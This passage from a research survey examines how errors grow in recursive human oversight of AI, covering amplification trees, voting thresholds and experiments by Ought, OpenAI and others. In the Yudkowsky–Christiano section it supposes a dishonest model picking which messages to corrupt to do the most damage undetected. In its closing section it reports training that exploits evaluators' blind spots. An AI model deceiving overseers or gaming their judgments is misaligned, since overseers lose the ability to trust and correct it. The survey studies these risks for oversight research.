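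They tried this on two tasks. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the model gave in or made another mistake 62% of the time. With the checkers, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong. In the other, a user tried to extract a password from a customer-service chatbot, and the checkers cut the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. On the mathematics task, the checkers approved 21% of wrong answers and only 73% of right ones.

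The method requires at least one good answer that checkers approve more often than any bad answer, but good answers don't have to match or be more common than bad ones. Watts and Sokol prove that, when this condition holds, more checkers and a suitable threshold can make failures as rare as one likes. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer on the mathematics problem and 160 times as much on the password task. But they sampled no more than 100 answers per task for these estimates, so they could easily have missed a rare bad answer that most checkers would approve. A stricter threshold would reject ordinary good answers more often than that bad answer, which would then make up a larger share of the answers that pass.

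## When do errors grow with each level of the tree?

Voting can reduce the error at one node, but the answer at the root of an amplification tree depends on many nodes. If a single wrong answer anywhere spoils the result, a 1% failure rate per node gives a tree of 364 nodes a 97% chance of failing. Errors stop growing if the people who combine the answers catch or outvote enough of the wrong ones. The clearest version of this condition comes from the theory of computers built from unreliable parts, where a three-way majority vote keeps errors from accumulating only if the component that takes the vote fails less than one time in six.

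### When one wrong answer spoils the root

Suppose the verdict on the tram line is right only if every judgment beneath it is right. If each of N judgments is independently wrong with probability ε, they are all right with probability (1 − ε)^N. The root is therefore wrong with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N

If each judgment has a 1% error rate, ten judgments give a 9.6% chance of failure, and an amplification tree can easily have more than ten. A tree with three subquestions per question and five levels below the root has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes, which raises the chance of failure to 97%. Keeping that chance down to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 36,000 at each node. With a 16% error rate, even a single question with three subquestions fails half the time.

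Distillation hides this growth without stopping it. A distilled model answers in one step, but if it imitates the team perfectly, it also reproduces the team's failures. A team that relies on ten calls to a model fails about ten times as often as the model. The model distilled from that team fails as often as the team did, and the next team fails about ten times as often again. Nine rounds would raise a failure rate of one in a billion to 63%.

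Christiano gave this warning when he proposed reliability amplification. His main concern was failures of intent, and the formula probably fits those better than honest mistakes. One malicious assistant may be able to ruin the whole result, but an honest mistake in the drainage estimate does no harm if the tram line is unaffordable anyway.

### When the person above can catch the mistake

Let s be the probability that a wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong. It is low if the subanswer matters little, or if the person who combines the answers usually notices mistakes. Suppose each question has b subquestions, each subanswer is wrong with probability e, and the person combining them makes a new mistake with probability ε. If errors are rare and independent, the error rate one level up is roughly

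ε + b × s × e

If b × s is below 1, the error rate levels off at about ε / (1 − b × s). If it is above 1, inherited errors multiply at each level until they are common. The table gives the exact error rate at the root for ε = 1% and three subquestions per question.

| Levels below the root | Every wrong subanswer does harm | Half do harm | One in five does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
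| 3 | 33% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 18% | 2.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 77% | 2.4% |

If each question has three subquestions, more than two-thirds of wrong subanswers have to be harmless or caught to keep errors from growing with each level. With ten subquestions, more than nine-tenths do. The product bs, the number of subquestions times the fraction of wrong subanswers that are neither harmless nor caught, is a simple measure of a decomposition's sensitivity to error. This sensitivity also limits how much error a debate can tolerate.

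People may not catch that many errors. When Shi and colleagues gave raters Gemini's answers to parts of a question, the committees were right on only 21.8% of the items that Gemini had got wrong on its own. If people at a node repaired about a fifth of the mistakes passed up to them, and the rest did harm, s would be about 0.8 and errors would more than double at each level. The value of s in real trees may be different, because these items were hard and Gemini had failed on the whole item instead of one known part. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will notice when an assistant's answer is wrong.

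### Voting at every node

A developer could instead have three people answer each question and let a computer count the votes. How well this works depends on whether the three people work from the same subanswers. Suppose again that every subanswer matters, nobody catches mistakes and each person errs 1% of the time. The results for the tree with five levels below the root are as follows.

| Arrangement | Judgments needed | Error at the root |
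|---|---|---|
| One person at each node | 364 | 97% |
| Three people vote, using the same subanswers | 1,092 | 10% |
| Three people vote, each with separate subanswers | 199,290 | 0.04% |

When three voters work from the same subanswers, a wrong subanswer misleads them all, so their votes can't correct it. Voting still makes each node more reliable, but errors accumulate as the tree grows. If each voter has separate subanswers, an error on one branch reaches only one of the three, but the number of judgments grows about ninefold with each level instead of threefold.

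Even separate branches help only if people are accurate enough. In this example, the votes keep errors from building up if each person errs less than about 3% of the time. At 5%, the root is wrong 11% of the time with five levels below it, and 99.7% of the time with eight.

Distilled models could make 199,290 judgments affordable, but only if they don't repeat one another's mistakes.

### Gaining both capability and reliability

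Christiano treats the two halves of this process as separate steps. Capability amplification lets an agent consult copies of itself, which makes it more capable but gives it more chances to fail. Reliability amplification makes failure rarer but reduces capability somewhat. He wanted to know when a developer could alternate the two steps to make the agent both more capable and more reliable.

Four quantities describe the trade:

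- Δ′ is the capability gained in one round of capability amplification.
- R′ is the factor by which that round multiplies the failure rate.
- Δ is the capability lost in one round of reliability amplification.
- R is the factor by which that round divides the failure rate.

Christiano's condition is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

To derive the condition, suppose a developer runs m rounds of capability amplification and n rounds of reliability amplification. Capability changes by mΔ′ − nΔ, so it rises if n/m is less than Δ′/Δ. The failure rate is multiplied by R′^m / R^n, so it falls if n/m is greater than log R′ / log R. Some ratio n/m satisfies both requirements exactly when log R′ / log R is less than Δ′/Δ, which rearranges to the condition. The logarithms appear because failure rates multiply from round to round, while changes in capability add.

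For example, if an agent relies on ten calls to a copy of itself, R′ is about 10. The panel of three in the previous section, which usually recognised bad proposals, cut the failure rate to 0.3 of its original value, so R is about 3.3. The developer would then need 1.9 rounds of voting for every round of capability amplification, and each round of voting would have to reduce capability by less than 52% of what a round of amplification adds. If the panel cut failures by only a tenth, the developer would need about 22 rounds of voting, and each would have to reduce capability by less than 5% of what a round of amplification adds.

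The prospects are much better if a vote works like an ordinary majority of three, which reduces a small failure rate of ε to about 3ε². If the rate starts at 0.1%, ten calls raise it to 1% and the vote reduces it to 0.03%. Another round would reduce it much further. But if the rate starts at 1%, ten calls raise it to 9.6% and the vote only brings it back to 2.6%. Errors therefore grow with each round only if the starting rate is above about 0.35%.

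Christiano thought the scheme was almost sure to work if votes reduced failures this steeply and the initial rate was low enough. He expected real panels to do less well, and called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The condition would be hard to test because capability has no agreed unit and all four quantities could change from one round to the next.

He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure limits how rare failures can become. If combining the answers takes judgment, the person who combines them will sometimes get it wrong even when the answers are right, whereas a computer can count votes almost perfectly.

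### When the combining judge also errs

John von Neumann analysed this problem for machines in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), based on lectures he gave in 1952. One of his basic components is the "majority organ", which takes three yes-or-no inputs and returns the majority answer. He asked whether a large machine could work reliably if such components sometimes failed.

Suppose three engineers report whether the tram's budget is adequate, and each is independently wrong with probability e. As before, their majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. A judge should pass on the majority view, but passes on the opposite with probability η. The judge's answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the judge reports it correctly, or if the majority is right and the judge misreports it. The error at the next level is therefore

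(1 − η)(3e² − 2e³) + η(1 − 3e² + 2e³) = η + (1 − 2η)(3e² − 2e³)

Repeating the calculation gives the error after any number of levels. In this table, the people at the leaves err as often as the judges above them.

| Combining error η | After 1 level | After 5 levels | After 10 levels | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 14.4% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 19.3% | 25.8% | 28.5% | 31.1% |
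| 20% | 26.2% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 50% |

At a judgment error rate of 5%, the errors level off almost at once. If the rate is 20%, they keep growing with each level until the answer at the root is no better than a coin toss.

To find the level at which errors settle, set the error at the next level equal to e. One solution is always e = ½, the coin toss. Dividing it out leaves (1 − 2η)(e² − e) + η = 0, and the smaller solution is

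e = ½ [1 − √((1 − 6η) / (1 − 2η))]

When η exceeds 1/6, the expression under the square root is negative and no such level exists. At exactly 1/6, the only level left is an error rate of 1/2, the same as a coin toss. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) uses this quadratic to give a short proof of von Neumann's observation that three-way voting can't reduce errors once η reaches 1/6.

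Below the threshold, the accuracy of the leaves has little effect on the error at the top of a deep tree. If η is 5% and the people at the leaves err 30% of the time, the error falls to 7.2% after five levels and continues towards 5.9%. If they never err, the error rises towards the same 5.9%.

The judge at the root affects the final error much more than a judge at a leaf. As Sun points out, the whole system can't be more reliable than its final component. In a deep tree where every judge errs 10% of the time, replacing only the root judge with one who errs 1% of the time would reduce the final error from 14.6% to 6.7%. The same replacement at a single leaf would make almost no difference, which is another reason to give the root question to someone who isn't tired.

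Von Neumann's proof that reliable computation is possible covered only components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, raised this limit to 1/6 and proved that no arrangement of three-input components in a tree can tolerate a higher failure rate. "Reliable" here means only that the error stays below some fixed level under 50%, however large the computation, so a final error of 31% would qualify.

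### From three answers to seven

More answers at each node make it possible to tolerate worse judges. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact threshold for components with any odd number of inputs, k:

½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C)

Here C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. For k = 3, C is 2 and the threshold is ½ − 2/6 = 1/6. As k grows, the threshold slowly approaches 50%. A tree would need 39 answers at every node to tolerate a combining error of 40%.

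The thresholds can be converted into agreement rates with the formula for two equally accurate, independent judges.

| Answers combined at each node | Combining error must stay below | Equivalent agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 72% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 64% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 60% |

Many agreement rates among people who judge AI answers are close to these values. The 73% agreement between Stiennon and colleagues' labelers and researchers implies an error of about 16%, just inside the limit for three answers, but the margin of error extends past the limit. Even at 16%, the error in a very deep tree would settle at 38%. The professionals in GDPval, with an implied error of 18%, would need five answers at each node, and Anthropic's crowdworkers, at 24.5%, would need seven.

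I would not read these comparisons as predictions. The people in those studies compared finished work, and someone who only had to report the majority answer from three engineers would err far less often. Combining answers about costs, flooding and staffing into a verdict on a tram line is probably closer to comparing finished work, but nobody in these studies measured it.

A node that combines only two answers has no majority when they differ. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that the limit for such components is lower, at about 8.9%.

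### Where real judgments break the model

Von Neumann's model assumes that errors are independent, that "yes" and "no" are equally easy to get wrong, and that every judge has the same known error rate. Real judgments break all of these assumptions, which usually makes the tree less reliable.

Correlated errors lower the threshold. Suppose that in a fraction r of votes, all three answers come from a common source, such as the same consultant's summary, and are right or wrong together, while errors in the other votes are independent. The correlation between any two answers' errors is then r. The largest combining error that three-way voting can tolerate falls from 16.7% to 14.3% when r is 0.2, and to 10% when r is 0.5. Since shared errors count as agreement, a developer who estimated η from agreement rates could also wrongly think the judges were below the threshold.

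On questions that mislead most people, each extra level of voting makes the result worse. If η is 5% and the leaves are wrong 60% of the time, the error climbs to 94%.

If judges favor one answer, long chains of reports drift towards it. Sun shows this for a single report that passes through many judges without a vote. Suppose each judge drops a reported fault 15% of the time and invents one 5% of the time. After enough judges, the final report mentions a fault 25% of the time whether or not the tram has one, so someone who reads "no fault" learns almost nothing about the tram.

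The error rates also have to be known precisely. Hajek and Weller's limit of 1/6 applies to components that are "reliably unreliable", meaning each fails at exactly the stated rate. If a component might fail less often, the proven safe limit is only 8.4%, and the true limit is between 8.4% and 16.7%. An error rate of 8.4% corresponds to about 85% agreement between independent judges. Of the groups that compared AI answers in the studies above, only the researchers who had already discussed their comparisons agreed that often.

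Finally, every leaf in von Neumann's majority tree answers the same question, so the tree can preserve an answer but can't work out a new one. An amplification tree divides the work, so perhaps only one person reads the soil survey. If that person and five others up the chain each misreport a yes-or-no finding 10% of the time, the root receives the wrong answer 37% of the time. Sun expresses the loss in terms of information. A judge with error rate η passes on at most (1 − 2η)² of the information about any one input, or 64% when η is 10%. Only several independent routes to the root can make up for this loss.

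Hajek and Weller's construction provides those routes by combining 3^L independent copies of an answer through L layers of majority votes before each working step. Even if components fail only 0.1% of the time, Hajek and Weller report that the known method uses about 31% of a machine's layers for correction, while the theory shows only that some tasks need at least 0.2%. To do the same, an amplification tree would need many people to read the soil survey separately and several teams to interpret it.

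### Yudkowsky and Christiano on combining imperfect parts

The calculations so far take the error rate at each node as given. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people at the nodes could even recognise some errors. Christiano added replies to the text.

Christiano described a system of people who each work for a single day and exchange messages, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky replied that good people can't steer such a system if they don't understand what it is doing. He imagined people who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day. They might carry out the steps of a design that depends on advanced calculus, but they couldn't tell whether the design was sound or harmful. s would be close to 1 for mistakes like these, because nobody at the node above could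 catch them.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't automatically make an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something inside it optimises for the wrong goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He thought the way to find out whether difficult work can be divided like this was to experiment on simple tasks. His reply is more about the system's intent than its accuracy.

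Yudkowsky also argued that when a model imitates people imperfectly, the kind of imperfection matters. An imitation of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that differed from a person in ways no human could detect might conceal almost anything. An average error rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Christiano accepted that the imitations would "mess up all over the place" and might not be competent, which he called another problem for amplification to solve. He aimed to ensure that being less intelligent did not make them misaligned.

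Yudkowsky gave an example of how small a dangerous error rate could be. In his example, a system exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest model picks a billion of them to replace, with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on each. It would replace about a thousand messages, or one in every trillion. Random errors at that rate might be harmless, but the model can choose the messages where a change does the most damage.

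Such a model would also be hard to detect. Yudkowsky estimated that developers would need about seven million comparisons with real people, who had each thought for a day, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the model was dishonest. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad model, but he did not explain the method in detail.

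One commenter on the post argued that if the agents only carry out their assigned steps, their individual alignment hardly matters, and safety depends on the procedure that combines their work. The same argument applies to accuracy. The engineers could all answer correctly about the depot's cost, its site and the drainage plan, while nobody asks whether the depot would block the drains. More votes on each question would not reveal that omission, because the answers were all correct.

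## What happened when people judged an argument or a book piece by piece?

Few researchers have had people each judge one piece of a problem and measured how often the combined answer is right. In the most direct test, from 2020, researchers split short arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each judge only one step. The best rule for combining the judgments was right on 69% of the arguments, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. When OpenAI used a similar method to summarise novels, the summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries of their parts. In two more recent experiments, people who checked an AI's answers with its help were no more accurate than the AI alone.

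### Film reviews, one step at a time

Researchers at Ought described the film experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) and called the method factored evaluation. Ought, a nonprofit, studied whether people can solve hard problems when each person sees only a small part.

1. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning that the expert was at least 90% confident either way.
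2. The same expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations.
3. Another expert added quotations from the review that undermined each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and rated how likely its claim was to be true, from 0% to 100%.
5. The whole argument passed only if every step passed.

Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims linked the quotations to the claim. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. An argument at this depth had about four steps, and seven or eight people judged each step. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

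To turn several ratings into one verdict, Ought chose which rating to use (the median, say, or the lowest) and how high it had to be for the step to pass. It chose these settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it considered only settings where more than 80% of the accepted claims were true, and picked the ones that accepted the most true claims.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
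|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The rows for depths 0 and 1 each include two more arguments than the row for depth 2. Most of the evidence for the apparent steady rise in accuracy with depth is weak. Judges at depth 0 knew nothing about the film, and they got only 20 of 51 claims right when they had to choose between true and false. Their 55% accuracy probably results from choosing the settings afterwards. Correct verdicts rose from 33 of 51 at depth 1 to 34 of 49 at depth 2, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ. Confirming a difference of five percentage points could take hundreds of arguments.

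### Why the average did badly

At depth 2, accuracy depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings.

| Rating used for each step | Rating needed to pass | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

The 69% in the earlier table also came from using almost the lowest rating, with a pass mark of 23%. Averaging, the usual way to deal with judges who disagree, would have evened out these judges' wide disagreement but not their shared tendency to rate steps as true. Most steps had an average rating above 50%, including steps whose claims the experts considered false. Raising the pass mark didn't solve the problem either. With the median rating and a pass mark of 75%, the rule rejected three-quarters of the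 true claims, and 40% of the claims it accepted were still false.

The very low ratings were more informative. Suppose four judges rate a step at 15%, 60%, 70% and 85%. Their average is 57.5%, so the step would pass a 50% threshold, but the judge who gave 15% may have noticed a flaw that the others missed. Nine of the false claims had at least one step whose 25th-percentile rating was below 25%, compared with one of the true claims.

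Using the lowest rating nearly gives every judge a veto. Each argument at depth 2 received about 32 ratings, so even rare mistakes could get a sound argument rejected. If judges gave unfairly low ratings at random, a rate of 2.7% would be enough to reject 14 of the 24 true claims, the number the best rule rejected. Adding judges would make this worse unless the pass mark was also lowered. So the best rule for judges who lean towards "true" doesn't benefit from errors cancelling out, which is what makes majority votes reliable.

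### What the judges and the experts missed

Ought then looked at why arguments failed under the rule that used the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%. It found that the rule had accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Those counts imply an accuracy of 57%, slightly below the 59% Ought reports.

In eight of the nine false positives, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. But the claim seemed to be supported by the subclaims, which were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point out what was missing, because rebuttals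 could contain only quotations and no quotation stated it.

Ought also blamed complicated steps in eight of the nine cases, and ambiguous or figurative language in three. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotations calling the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation.

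Indirect evidence was the most common problem among the twelve rejected true claims, affecting six. For example, a reviewer may show approval by describing a film's scenes at length without writing a sentence that praises it. In eight cases, the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to the error through mistakes such as overly specific subclaims or unclear evidence. Better judges would not have solved those problems, which came from how the expert had divided the question.

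Bowkis and colleagues expect some parts of a hard question to still be hard after the question is divided. In their example, a judge must decide how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly working against its overseers. Existing protocols assume one person can judge such a part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues still consider division useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Many of Ought's steps were probably easier than reading the whole review, but that wasn't enough to make the verdicts reliable.

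The experiment had other weaknesses, most of which Ought acknowledges. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited two levels of support. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded ratings from people who said this had influenced them. Judges of the main claim at depth 2 could read more text than those at depth 1. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, when Ought still planned further experiments. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no newer ones.

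### A novel in 200 pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger tree, in which a model did most of the tasks. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the book. This usually took three levels above the passages.

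People supplied the training signal at individual nodes, either by writing a summary or by choosing the better of two written by the model. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours, and summarising it took over an hour more. Together, these took at least 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At the lowest level this was a passage from the book, but at every higher level it was a set of summaries that might already contain mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up couldn't detect this mistake, so they would count a summary that repeated the proposal as accurate and might mark down one that left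 out this seemingly important event.

Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level. Part of the gap may instead arise because people who have just spent 12 hours with a book notice omissions that would not bother someone who had read only a page of summaries.

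Summarizing also lost information. Another model scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, when it answered questions about a story from the summaries one level below the top. It scored 18.5 when it used only the final summary. A shorter text has to leave something out, so this loss isn't necessarily error. But the process can't capture some themes at all. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with approval that no single sentence expressed.

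Poor summaries made the judging worse too. The two labelers who had read a whole book agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time. In the training tasks, labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from seemed less coherent to them. The earlier formula for error growth, ε + b × s × e, treats a judge's own error rate ε as fixed. If ε instead rises by c points for each point of error in the subanswers, errors stop growing only if b × s + c is below 1, which is harder to achieve.

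This could help explain why training on the whole tree worked no better than training on one small part of it, the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. They suggest noisy comparisons at the higher levels or poor choices of training settings as possible causes, and they can't rule out a bug. More training on the lowest level generally improved ratings one level up. This tree had no votes to correct a bad summary, whereas in a tree of majority votes the accuracy of the leaves soon stops mattering.

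Wu and colleagues would have preferred to have labelers judge summaries against the book and consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler method because their models could take in only a limited amount of text and the change would have made the labelers' work harder. Labelers with access to the book would probably catch many errors, but they would have to suspect a mistake before looking it up, and they would not suspect one if a summary of a Jane Austen novel wrongly included a marriage proposal.

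### People who check an AI with its own help

People at the higher nodes of an amplification tree work with answers from an assistant that may know more than they do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

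Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation, that people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern fits the explanation, but it may also have arisen because hard questions led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time.

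A person who accepts the model's answer whenever they are unsure can seem to be overseeing it well. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the person knows 30% of them and guesses the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person scores 65% alone. If they answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, they score 82.5%, better than the model, without examining any of its arguments. This advantage disappears if a newer model knows everything the person knows.

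Recchia and colleagues tested people on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, using questions that few participants could answer unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of their paper, gives the details. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. When asked directly, the model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%.

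By a rough count from these figures, people gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but rejected its answer on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. The model itself argued for the right answer this time in 20 of those 72 conversations, so 72 overstates people's success. In 40 of the 72, people exposed contradictions or pieced together useful information. That is about a fifth of the model's errors, similar to the share that the committees in Shi and colleagues' study got right, though the tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

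Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant benefit in the comparison they had planned.

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers and gave them more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that the answer was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, which split the checking into a few smaller parts. For a Lojban translation, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two disputed verbs and checking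 the grammar separately.

The list of suggested questions didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. In the first wave of 67 people, the list seemed to make them slightly worse (72% against 74%). The second wave, which had different instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers, showed no such effect. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's twelve wrong answers thought that only 39% of the suggested questions, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

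After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant reasoned that the AI had to be correct because nothing they found "specifically disputed" its answer. Finding nothing is a reason for slightly more confidence. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and a search would expose a fifth of its mistakes, confidence should rise to 79% after a search that finds no problem. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, rather than rise as it did in the experiment, because some searches would expose the mistake.

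Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Lack of expertise or misleading material online could have produced much the same result, especially with only twelve wrong answers. Whatever the cause, people would be repeating the model's errors, so a vote among people who had all seen its answer might not correct them.

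Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate between AIs on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared it with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. It reports that people's accuracy improved by 4% to 10% more with debate than with consultancy. People with mainstream beliefs gained most, up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, and sceptics who had started with wrong judgments gained 4.7%.

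Such a gain depends on what the consultant does. In some earlier debate experiments, researchers told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. A real assistant usually defends its own answer, which makes it harder to beat. This arrangement is called open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a leading model. Their own experiments used models from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so people have less to gain by disagreeing with them and probably more trouble finding the remaining mistakes.

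### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) added levels of review instead of splitting the question. Two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. A third read both answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, someone did the same with two of these critiques, and so on. The 32 annotators had university degrees and answered 64 questions in each subject.

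With human-written work, accuracy rose at every level of critique the researchers tested. The table shows results for the two subjects with three levels, and compares them with a majority vote that took about as much work as the third level.

| Subject | Direct answer | Critique | Second level | Third level | Majority of seven direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% | 86% |
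| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% | 57% |

This is the best evidence so far that people at higher levels can correct errors made at lower ones. If two mathematics answers had independent errors, at least one would be right 89% of the time, so critics who reached 83% must have been fairly good at recognising the right answer or working it out themselves. The improvement from the second level to the third is less certain, because in mathematics it came from just two questions.

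The improvement was less consistent when Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the answers and lower-level critiques for harder questions on which the models outperformed the annotators.

| Subject and model | Direct answer by a person | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, large model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, small model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
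| English, large model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four cases, by the equivalent of one to three questions out of 64. At that level, people's accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below to 3.9 points above that of the AI critiques they read. They had learned a lot from the models but added little of their own.

Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for studying critiques, but it excludes the errors that all copies of a model share, which are the hardest for a person to notice. Each critic could read the original question and all the earlier work, while each of Ought's judges saw only one step. The experiment shows that a second look can help, but it doesn't test whether people can judge a problem when none of them sees all of it.

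### How shallow the trees have been

None of these experiments comes close to the deep trees that recursive oversight would need.

| Study | Depth | Size | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Up to 2 levels | About 4 steps | Judged every step |
| Wu and colleagues | Usually 3 levels | About 200 passages | Wrote or compared summaries at selected nodes |
| Wen and colleagues | Up to 3 levels of critique | 7 answers and critiques | Wrote all of them, or only the last |
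| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 1 level | 6 suggested questions | Researched and answered the main question |

The book trees were much larger than the others only because a model filled them in. Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people do this. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests how well AI systems can reproduce published AI research, had a similar problem. Its marking schemes divide each paper into hundreds of requirements, and expert graders needed tens of hours to work through one scheme, so the developers used a model as the judge. They note that the breakdown can be less detailed if the judge is more reliable.

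Ought's judges were unreliable, and Ought proposed using simpler steps in larger trees, which it hoped would eventually reach a depth of five. If every claim had three subclaims, an argument of that depth would have 121 steps to judge. At seven or eight ratings per step, as in the film experiment, one argument would need about 900 ratings, a third of the number Ought collected in the whole study.

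## Does training on flawed judgments filter the errors out or exploit them?

Training can filter out some errors and exploit others. When a model learns from many human judgments, random errors mostly cancel out. Errors that recur on the same kind of question remain, and a model trained for high scores tends to exploit them. In one experiment, randomly reversing a tenth of people's preferences lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In another, training on human approval raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65% but barely improved the model's accuracy.

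### How training averages out random errors

A model trained to predict people's scores usually learns to predict their average, because the average minimizes mean squared error. If tram designs without a soil survey deserve 3 out of 10, but assessors give them 5 on average because many don't notice the omission, the model learns to give them 5. Training on 1,000 scores with a standard deviation of 2 points can reduce the random error to about 0.06 points, but it leaves the two-point bias unchanged.

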